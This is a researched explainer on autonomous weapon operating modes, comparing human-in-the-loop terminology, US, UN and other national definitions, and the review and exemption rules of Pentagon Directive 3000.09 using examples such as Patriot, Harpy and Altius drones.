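# Operating modes of autonomous weapons and the criteria for switching between them

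## The steps of an attack and the four modes

An operating mode is a setting on a weapon that fixes which steps of an attack the machine performs and which need a person. Many weapons have more than one mode. The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and, since upgrades that began in 1988, short-range ballistic missiles. It has two modes, which use the same crew, radar and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its computer finds targets and ranks them by threat, but the system fires only when an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires at the targets on its list unless an operator stops it.

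Automating more of an attack makes a weapon faster and helps it keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, as a former Pentagon official argued in War on the Rocks, drawing on the war in Ukraine. Automation also raises the risk that the weapon hits the wrong target before anyone notices the mistake.

### From detection to assessment

An attack can be divided into seven steps: detect, track, identify, select, decide to fire, guide and assess. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for Patriot crews, lists nine events between search and kill assessment. Hawley (2017) uses four steps (observe, orient, decide, act) in *Patriot Wars*, an Army engineering psychologist's account of more than 35 years around the system.

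In a Patriot system, the radar first searches its sector of sky for objects. Once it is tracking an object steadily, the software keeps updating the object's position and sets how often the radar checks it again. To identify the object as friendly or hostile, the version of the software that the U.S. Army described in 1987 adds up points for and against it. Enough positive points make it a friend or an assumed friend, enough negative points make it hostile, and anything in between stays unknown. An aircraft that correctly answers a coded electronic challenge becomes a "true friend", a label that operators can remove but not assign.

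Selecting an object means singling it out for attack, which is a separate step from identifying what it is. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an operator can select either an individual target or a specific target group, meaning a discrete set such as one particular formation of tanks. "All tanks of this model" is a type of target and does not count as a group. Patriot's software prepares for selection by listing the most threatening eligible objects in order, in what the Army calls the to-be-engaged queue. The mode determines who or what selects targets from that queue.

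Selecting a target and deciding to fire can happen at the same time. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode does both with one press of the engage switch. But a weapon that flies for a long time may strike well after a person selected the target.

After launch, the Patriot missile of 1987 followed radar commands almost to the target. For the last stretch, it picked up radar energy reflecting off the target and sent its measurements to the computer on the ground, which calculated corrections and sent them back. This repeated until the missile reached the target. The battery then evaluated and recorded the result.

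### Who performs each step

The four modes differ in which steps a person performs and which the machine performs. The table shows the typical division, though individual weapons differ from it in some cells.

| Step | Remotely controlled | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, through the weapon's sensors | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
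| Track | Person, often with software help | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Machine or person | Machine; operator can correct it | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine; operator can overrule it | Machine |
| Decide to fire | Person | Person; machine may time the shot | Machine, unless the operator stops it | Machine |
| Guide | Person steers | Machine | Machine; operator may be able to abort | Machine |
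| Assess | Person | Person, with data from the machine | Machine reports, operator judges | Machine, or a person afterwards |

Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns the fourth row, the choice of what to attack. Under the Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in on them, as long as an operator chooses what to attack. If the machine makes that choice, the weapon is autonomous, even if everything else about it stays the same. The machine does much the same work in the last two columns, but in one of them a person watches it and has the means to stop it.

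Patriot's semi-automatic mode therefore belongs in the semi-autonomous column, and its automatic mode in the operator-supervised one.

A table of modes shows who has to act, but not how much thought they give to the decision. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator may do little of the choosing. Patriot crews in semi-automatic mode, for example, engage targets mostly in the order of the computer's queue. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to United Nations talks as saying that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strike the weapon recommends exercises little if any judgement.

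### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms, which describe where a human stands in relation to a "loop" of decisions. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, defines three positions. With a human "in the loop", the machine does something and then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human "on the loop", the machine does not wait, but a person can step in and stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts and nobody can step in.

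The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous ones. A remotely controlled weapon has a human in the loop at nearly every step.

The match is loose because each phrase fits one moment in the attack better than the whole attack. The Congressional Research Service classifies "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their own on a target that a person picked, as in-the-loop weapons. But after launch, the person who fired the missile may be unable to call it back. Patriot in automatic mode is nearly the reverse, since nobody has to approve the shot but an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

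Being on the loop also requires a person who can do the job. Hawley considers people very poor at supervising a nearly autonomous system, because they must stay vigilant for long periods and have a broad grasp of the situation when something goes wrong. He judges that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. If he is right, the switch setting alone can't establish whether a system is supervised or fully autonomous, because that also depends on the quality of the crew.

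Militaries nonetheless write doctrine in these terms. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports on a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved that April. The revision describes a future move from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, which amounts to a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

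### Why "automated" answers a different question

A system is automated when it follows fixed rules, so that the same input gives the same predictable response. This describes how the machine works, whereas the operating mode describes which steps a person performs. Another essay in War on the Rocks separates three things that can vary independently but that people tend to group together as "autonomy": the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision that the machine takes over.

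Patriot is automated in both engagement modes because its software does the point-scoring, using values and weights that crews load before operations begin. It is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised autonomous in automatic mode. On air-defence systems of this kind, "automatic mode" is only the name of a setting and does not imply that the other setting is not automated.

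A fully autonomous weapon can also be fairly simple. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and it needs no learning software to home in on a radar signal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition. A remotely controlled drone may carry image-recognition software whose errors are hard to foresee, even though a person flies it and gives the command to fire.

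Some writers use these words differently. In the literature that Firlej and Taeihagh survey, "automatic" usually means a simple mechanical response, "automated" means a more complex system of rules, and "autonomous" means a machine with some ability to learn. Patriot in automatic mode would not be autonomous by that usage, although it picks targets and fires at them. CNAS finds no clear dividing lines along this scale of machine intelligence, so the scale is a poor basis for deciding when a person must approve a shot.

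Predictable rules can still give wrong answers. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The operators have to resolve those, if they have the time and expertise.

### Different modes for different steps

Weapons often run different steps of an attack in different modes, which a single label for the whole weapon obscures. Patriot, for example, has one setting for engagement and another for identification, which can be automatic or manual. In manual identification, every new object starts as unknown and an operator has to assign it an identity. In 1987 the U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it considered software with the right criteria faster, more reliable and more consistent than crews at identifying aircraft. With that setting, a crew could still make the decision to fire, but only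 among objects the software had already classified.

Firlej and Taeihagh similarly divide weapons in general into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger autonomously, and some also navigate autonomously, but their targeting is not autonomous. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to target autonomously, but its other three functions are not autonomous.

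Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. It cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that a system that uses AI only to navigate does not necessarily qualify. Navigation causes much of the confusion about autonomous weapons because a drone without a pilot looks autonomous.

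A drone can handle much of its own flying while people select the targets. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact.

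A Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 reportedly reversed this. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, people directed the drone to the station, and its onboard software then chose which object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. Three civilians died. Whether this was autonomous target selection depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the operators selected it and the software only chose where on it to strike, but if the target was the specific object hit, the software selected it.

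A weapon's technical capacity does not determine its mode. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drones can carry out the whole mission cycle by themselves. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. The drones could be autonomous weapons, but they are reportedly used as semi-autonomous ones through a mix of system design and standing procedure.

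### The orders around the mode

The crew sets the machine's mode, which determines what the machine does. In every mode, separate orders govern what the crew may do with it.

Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its units may use force. Engagement authority is the right to order or permit fire at a target. It belongs to a designated level of command, which may be the crew at the console or a much higher headquarters.

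Weapons control status is an air-defence order that sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. Under "weapons free", the unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

Commanders can change a unit's authority to fire without changing the weapon's mode. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the units, withdrew their authority to engage targets, even in self-defence. Hawley recounts that Patriot could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically authorised it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that authorisation, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat,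 though its automatic mode still worked.

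## How national definitions separate the modes

Governments have not agreed on what makes a weapon autonomous, so a weapon's class depends partly on whose definition is used. The Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars by itself, is autonomous under the American definition. It is only automated under Britain's 2017 definition, and it arguably falls outside Russia's because it is a munition.

The American definitions, set out in Directive 3000.09, are the easiest to apply to a particular weapon because they come with examples and exclusions. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early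 December, so the 2023 text still appears to be current.

### The American definitions, phrase by phrase

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The phrase "once activated" means that only human involvement after activation counts in deciding whether a weapon is autonomous. A weapon can still be autonomous if people choose beforehand where to send it, when to switch it on and what kinds of object it may attack.

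"Select and engage" requires a weapon to be able to do both, so one that only proposes targets or only homes in on a chosen target does not qualify.

"Without further intervention" means that the weapon can operate without a person, even if a crew is watching and ready to stop it. The directive therefore treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, although many people place them between autonomous and human-controlled weapons.

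The 2012 version used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, which limits the significance of the change.

To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. The glossary's examples of failure include jamming and degraded communications. A drone that can be stopped only by radio fits this definition poorly unless it does something safe when it loses the link, because its operator can no longer stop it.

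A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Almost every hard case depends on the meaning of a few words in this definition.

A semi-autonomous weapon is defined by what it is "intended to" do. A homing missile that veers off and hits the wrong tank therefore still counts as one, because it was not meant to choose its own target. A weapon with an autonomous capability that nobody uses can also count as semi-autonomous. Since an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, such a weapon can satisfy both definitions. The directive's approval rules resolve this overlap by intended use, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from the special senior review if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

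"Selected by an operator" means that a person must choose the target, but the definition does not require the choice to be careful or recent. An operator who taps a box that software has drawn around a vehicle has selected that vehicle. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. That did not make them autonomous, because the operator had already chosen the target.

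A separate rule covers the quality of the choice. It requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed meaning. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances.

The term "specific target group" lets one human decision cover several targets, such as the aircraft in one flight or the ships in one flotilla. If the group didn't have to be specific, an operator could "select" every tank of one model in a country, and a weapon that hunted them for hours would count as semi-autonomous.

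The directive has no separate class for remote control. Its glossary defines a remotely operated platform as one whose operator is not on board, but does not specify who or what selects the targets. The directive explicitly excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. It excludes mines even though they arguably meet its definition of an autonomous weapon, since they go off without an operator.

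To classify a weapon under the directive, one can go through these steps:

1. Check the list of exclusions, then list every mode the weapon has and classify each one separately.
2. For each mode, find out who settles on the individual target or the specific group after activation. If an operator does, the mode is semi-autonomous.
3. If the machine does, find out whether an operator can stop an engagement in time, including when something has broken. If so, the mode is operator-supervised autonomous. If not, it is what most people call fully autonomous.
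4. Write down what enforces the answer: the hardware, a software lock, or an instruction to the crew.

The directive does not include the last step, but the step is worth adding because a weapon can change class without being modified if only a manual requires the crew to make it wait for consent.

### Missiles that lock on after launch

Some missiles leave the launcher before they can detect their target. The crew picks a ship, for example, and the missile flies towards where the ship should be. The missile switches on its seeker as it gets near, and the seeker searches an area called the acquisition basket. The missile then locks on to something in the basket and homes in on it.

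A missile that switches on its seeker after launch picks an object itself, in the narrowest sense. The Department of Defense nonetheless classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, on the condition that crews use tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the basket, the area the seeker searches, when the seeker switches on. A person chooses the target, and the crew relies on timing and geometry to make the missile hit it, since a missile with only one ship in its basket has no other ship to pick.

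How well this works depends on the flight time and the traffic. A ship at 30 knots covers just under one kilometre in a minute and about nine in ten minutes. After a short flight over empty sea, the selected ship is probably the only one the seeker can find. After a long flight into a busy strait, the seeker's search area may also contain a tanker and two ferries, and hitting the selected ship then depends on the missile's ability to tell ships apart.

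The directive sets no minimum probability. "Maximize" is also a weak standard, because a crew can do its best in a bad situation and still have poor odds. Someone judging a particular shot needs to know what else could have been in the basket and how the crew knew.

### A tank formation after 20 minutes

Just Security describes a harder case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. The formation is nominally a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

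At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in the 20 minutes between detection and the swarm's takeoff. If the tanks began to scatter right after detection, they could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 km, or about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay. It would have been about 20 square kilometres five minutes after detection, and would reach about 707 by the end of a ten-minute flight. Rivers, woods and roads would shrink the real search area, but it would still be far larger than the ground the operator was looking at.

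The tanks are arguably still the selected group, because the operator chose a set of vehicles and driving apart does not change which vehicles are in it. This argument is sound if a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank since the selection and passes the tracks to the swarm, because the drones then attack the vehicles that a person chose.

The argument fails without those tracks, because the drones then have only a description of the tanks and a rough idea of where they might be. They are effectively searching for any tank of that model within 314 square kilometres or more. A type of target does not count as a specific group under the directive, even when the search area is bounded. If the operator selected ten tanks, thirty others of the same model are in the circle, and all are equally easy to find, a drone that attacks the first one it finds has a one-in-four chance of hitting a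 tank the operator chose. The other thirty may also be lawful targets, but no operator selected them.

Just Security says it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the scattered tanks, and that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgement. It wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a group of targets must be. The existing text partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get more input from an operator. A brigade could therefore decide before launch how long a selection stays valid. Once it expires, an operator would have to select the tanks again from fresh images, or the commander would have to treat the search as an autonomous attack and have the authority to order one.

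### Britain, NATO, France, China and Russia

Other governments have drawn the line elsewhere, often at a much higher level of autonomy. Their statements below date from 2017 to 2024, and any of these positions may have changed since.

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, separated automated systems, which follow programmed rules, from autonomous ones. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action to bring about a desired state. No weapon of the time came close to meeting this definition, so Britain could say it had no autonomous weapons while operating systems that could fire by themselves. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

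Britain has since moved away from that wording without adopting a new definition. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A second Lords committee called for a working definition in December 2023, and the government declined in 2024. The 2022 policy limits what British forces may do, but it is hard to use to classify weapons because the appropriate amount of human involvement depends on the context.

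NATO's agreed terminology is close to the older British idea. It describes an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach goals within set parameters, using what it has learned and its changing awareness of the situation. The system's course of action may be unpredictable. The definition covers machines in general and does not mention targets, so a supply truck that plans its own route could count as autonomous, while a weapon that follows simple rules might not, even if it attacks without human approval.

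France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2021 opinion, the defence ministry's ethics committee reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without military command assessing the situation. France has said it will not develop these. Partially autonomous weapons may identify and engage targets within limits of time, place and conditions that commanders set. This class includes much of what the Pentagon calls autonomous, so France's promise covers far less than an American reader might think.

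China's 2018 paper for the United Nations talks gave the strictest definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, listing five basic characteristics: it is lethal, no human intervenes or has control during the entire process, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns from its environment in ways that may exceed human expectations. A weapon with all five would be useless to most armies and probably illegal for them to use. In 2022 China proposed classifying autonomous weapons with these characteristics as unacceptable, and those that humans can suspend at any time as acceptable.

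Russia's papers for the same talks, including one from 2022, describe a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" meant to carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Ordnance includes munitions, so on a plain reading the definition excludes one-way attack drones, the subject of much of the current argument about autonomy.

A government that expects rules on "autonomous weapons" has a reason to define the term so that it excludes the government's own weapons. The American definition is less open to the suspicion that it was written this way, since it covers systems that US forces have used for decades.

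### The United Nations text

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. The *Rolling text* (December 18, 2025), drafted by a group of government experts known as the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated set of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", the class includes systems that only damage objects or cause injury.

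One of the longest arguments of the 2025 talks was over including the word "identify" in the definition of autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that the chair's text then mentioned only selecting and engaging targets. The December version put "identify" back, according to the group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Adding this third task narrows the definition, because a weapon is excluded if a person identifies the target. A government could then argue that loading a library of radar signals into a drone counts as identifying its targets in advance. The December text rules out that argument by adding that a weapon still meets the definition even if an operator sets the target's parameters.

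The definition in paragraph 25 of the group's final report of September 2026 has replaced that text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair explained before adoption that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that a weapon's design purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but adopted none.

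The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they only name a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system remains in the class. This matches the American rule almost exactly and gives the same answer for the scattered tanks.

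The two texts differ on whether intended use affects a weapon's classification. Under the American directive, a weapon that could attack by itself may be semi-autonomous if its owner intends it to attack only targets an operator has selected. On the chair's reading, the capability alone makes it a lethal autonomous weapon system. A Patriot battery would then qualify even while its crew approves every shot, because the same equipment has a mode that doesn't require approval.

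Paragraph 25 is a non-binding working description. Turkey, which makes attack drones, stated for the record that it considers the paragraph descriptive and open to later changes. By contrast, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged governments not to weaken the July draft of the paragraph or reduce its scope. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries agreed in November to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. The wording could therefore change again.

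### The same weapon in different classes

The table applies five of these definitions to four cases. The entries follow from the published wording and are not official rulings.

| Weapon and use | United States, 2023 | UN chair's reading, 2026 | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 | Russia, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on-after-launch missile fired at one chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | Outside: people chose the target | Automated | Outside: does not learn | Outside: a munition |
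| Patriot in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Inside | Automated | Outside: crew can stop it | Outside: has operators |
| Harpy searching an area for radars | Fully autonomous | Inside | Automated | Outside: does not learn | Outside: a munition |
| Altius, as reportedly operated | Semi-autonomous | Inside, if it can attack without consent | Unclear | Outside: operator decides | Outside: operator decides |

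Whether a Harpy drone is autonomous under the American definition can depend on its mission, even though its hardware and software stay the same. In one mission, people decide where to send it and which radar signals it should respond to, and the drone attacks an emitter that it finds. This use is autonomous because nobody has selected that particular radar. If a crew instead launches a Harpy at one known radar, with no other transmitter in range that it could mistake for the target, the case looks much like the missile and the lone ship, and the crew could reasonably call it semi-autonomous.

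Anduril's Altius family of drones is harder to classify because accounts of it differ. Just Security reports that the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm through Lattice, the company's software. Anduril's marketing suggests that they are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, but its chief executive's account of how operators use them suggests that they are semi-autonomous.

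Under the directive, the drones' classification depends on whether they have a mode meant to attack without an operator's consent. If they do, that mode is autonomous, no matter how rarely anyone uses it. If the software always waits for an operator, the drones are semi-autonomous, even though their makers could remove the wait. The only public evidence that the software always waits is a 2023 interview, and the restraint reportedly comes partly from operating procedure. A buyer would need to know how much of the restraint depends on procedure, because an operator in a hurry can skip a procedure but not a software lock.

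### Hardware, setting or use

These cases reflect a dispute over whether "autonomous" describes what the equipment can do, how its crew has set it, or how people actually use it.

The UN chair's reading goes by the equipment, which outsiders can examine without having to trust anyone's promises. A crew can change a setting in seconds, and a commander under pressure can withdraw an order that limited the weapon. An army facing a swarm also cares about what the swarm can do. However, this reading puts a crew that approves every shot in the same class as one that lets the computer fire, although the risks to a friendly aircraft are very different. Capability is also less fixed than it used to be, since a software update can add new capabilities overnight.

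Defining the mode by the weapon's setting avoids the first of these problems. A commander then knows what the machine will do next and what the crew has to do, which is the information needed during an attack. The directive allows for this approach by recognising that one weapon may have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The approach works well for Patriot, which has a clear switch between two modes, but less well for a weapon like Altius, whose limits may be set partly by instructions to the crew.

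Just Security argues that definitions should cover how a weapon is used, because a weapon is autonomous both through being technically able to act on its own and through "the choice to let it do so". This puts the responsibility on the people who made the choice, and it explains why the same drone can raise no concern in one war and a great deal in another.

It is hard to prove which mode an operator chose. A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters and supply convoys, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this, saying that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. The case is still unsettled five years later because its classification depends on what someone did at a console rather than on any visible feature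 of the drone.

The best way to classify a weapon depends on who needs the classification. Officials deciding whether to buy or approve a weapon should classify it by its most autonomous setting, since a later commander may want to use that setting. A crew needs to know the current setting. For an investigator after a strike, how the weapon was used matters most, and the best evidence of that is a log of settings and operator commands. Classifying the setting and recording the weapon's capability alongside it preserves the most information.

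### Whether targeting software is part of the weapon

The other dispute is about what counts as part of the weapon. The choice of target may happen in software far from the drone or missile that most people picture as the autonomous weapon.

CSIS argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right, because the American definition is based on a function, selecting and engaging targets, and doesn't specify what the system is made of. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike performs that function as fully as a drone does. If the directive covers only the drone, the part that makes the decision is exempt from the tests and lines of responsibility that the directive is meant to create. CSIS therefore proposes a definition that covers any "agent" able to select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is the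 software that commands one.

The war in Ukraine lends some support to the argument. CSIS counts around 400 types of Ukrainian drone, and a typical strike by one small drone requires three to six people to carry out. Both armies want software to do more of that work. Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, already combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. If a system like that began assigning targets without human approval, an inspector who examined only the drones might find simple machines that fly where they are directed.

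Patriot supports CSIS too, since nobody would classify its missiles alone and ignore the computer on the ground.

Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need updating but not an overhaul, starting with how they apply to existing weapons and how tightly bounded a target group must be. It agrees that autonomy may come to lie more in a network than in any one weapon, and that it's unclear where AI systems that plan operations and propose courses of action would fall within those definitions. But it asks the Pentagon to sort such systems into clear categories by how they are used, and does not propose calling all of them weapons.

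The best reason for this caution is the breadth of CSIS's proposal, which would cover any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that could include a program that sorts satellite images or plans fuel deliveries for a bomber squadron. A class that large would no longer help identify the systems that choose targets, and reviewers would spend their time on software that never does. The directive currently avoids this problem by excluding systems that are not weapon systems.

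Classifying the software and weapon together removes much of the problem. The December 2025 UN text does this by describing an integrated combination of weapons and technological components, and the American wording allows it. Suppose software chooses a building and sends the coordinates to a missile, and nobody reviews the choice. The missile only flies to a point it was given, but no operator selected the target, so the combination can't be semi-autonomous. If an officer picks the building from a list drawn up by the software, the combination is semi-autonomous, even if the officer gave the choice very little thought.

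One targeting system may serve hundreds of kinds of weapon and also do work unrelated to attacks, so there are too many combinations to classify. CSIS's approach would let the Pentagon examine the software once. That is a strong reason to test targeting software separately, even for those who think calling it a weapon goes too far.

The two sides also use "fully autonomous" differently, which makes them seem to disagree about the facts more than they do. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls the drone fully autonomous but writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. The V2U could fail to meet that standard and still be autonomous under Directive 3000.09, which requires only that it select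 and engage targets by itself.

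## Rules on which modes a weapon may have

The kinds of modes a weapon has determine who must approve it. In the United States, a drone that attacks only targets an operator has picked goes through the ordinary procurement process. If the drone also has a mode in which it picks its own targets, it usually needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, once before development and again before troops use it in operations.

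Directive 3000.09 does not ban any of the four modes. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official whose Pentagon office revised the directive, calls the supposed ban a myth, along with the claim that the directive requires a human in the loop whenever a unit uses force.

### The senior review

The first review comes before "formal development", which begins at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. Research and experiments happen earlier, so a laboratory doesn't need senior approval to build a drone that picks its own targets and try it on a test range. But a prototype counts as fielded once troops use it in operations.

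The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners supports them.

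Much of the second review checks whether the plans from the first one worked:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, procedures and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Limits on the attack | The weapon stops or asks for input if it can't finish within the intended time and area | No separate check |
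| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Crew | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
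| AI | Plans follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Actual use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The directive sets no numerical limits for these checks, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for an operator to react, so the officials have to decide what is good enough for each weapon. That makes sense for a rule that covers both torpedoes and small drones, but it means outsiders can't tell how strict the review is.

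No part of the Pentagon triggered the full review in the policy's first ten years, as the official then responsible for the policy confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). War on the Rocks describes the reviews as a simple checklist based on existing rules, and argues that fear of bureaucracy has held back autonomous weapons more than the rules themselves. The lack of reviews is consistent with that argument, which comes from someone who worked on the policy, but it could also mean that programmes designed their weapons to stay within the exemptions.

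Once a weapon is fielded, the Department of Defense requires commanders to use it in line with its testing, training and approval. They may not modify an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption without senior approval.

### Four exemptions and a waiver

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against time-critical or saturation attacks. They may select and attack only materiel, meaning equipment.
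3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by disabling a drone's electronics.

The second exemption covers attacks that leave a person the least time to approve each shot. If six missiles will reach a ship within a minute, the crew may not have time to approve every interception. The targets are also easier to tell apart from civilians than a truck on a road is. The third exemption is looser because it applies even if the attack is neither fast nor large.

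The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's general dictionary and does not explain whether the term covers a crewed aircraft, which is equipment with a person inside. Patriot's automatic mode can fire at such aircraft. A programme office that wants the exemption for an air-defence system should settle this question in writing, because mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile is one of the worst errors the system can make.

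An exempt weapon still needs ordinary approvals, realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon's procurement rules are also supposed to require the programme to document why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require anyone to carry out the skipped review later. In a long war almost every need is urgent, so the deputy secretary would be wise to include an end date in each waiver.

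### Two weapons through the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. It comes down to four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend crewed platforms or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks?
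3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

A yes to any of them sends the weapon through the ordinary process. Four noes send it to the senior officials.

The operator of an imaginary attack drone picks a vehicle on a screen, and the drone follows and hits it. The answer to the first question is yes, so the army buys the drone without a senior review. A year later, the manufacturer offers a software update with a "search" mode. In this mode, the operator draws a five-kilometre square on a map, and the drone attacks any vehicle inside it that matches a stored library of enemy types.

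The update leaves the airframe, camera and warhead unchanged, but the answer to the first question is now no because the drone has a mode meant for autonomous use and no earlier senior approval covers it. The original version never needed that approval. The second and third answers are no because the drone hunts for targets instead of defending anything, and the fourth is no because it carries a warhead. The update therefore needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The directive specifically includes modifications that turn existing non-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones.

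The army could avoid the review by having the manufacturer leave out the search mode. If the mode stayed in the software and crews were told never to use it, the case for an exemption would be much weaker, because a later commander could drop the instruction.

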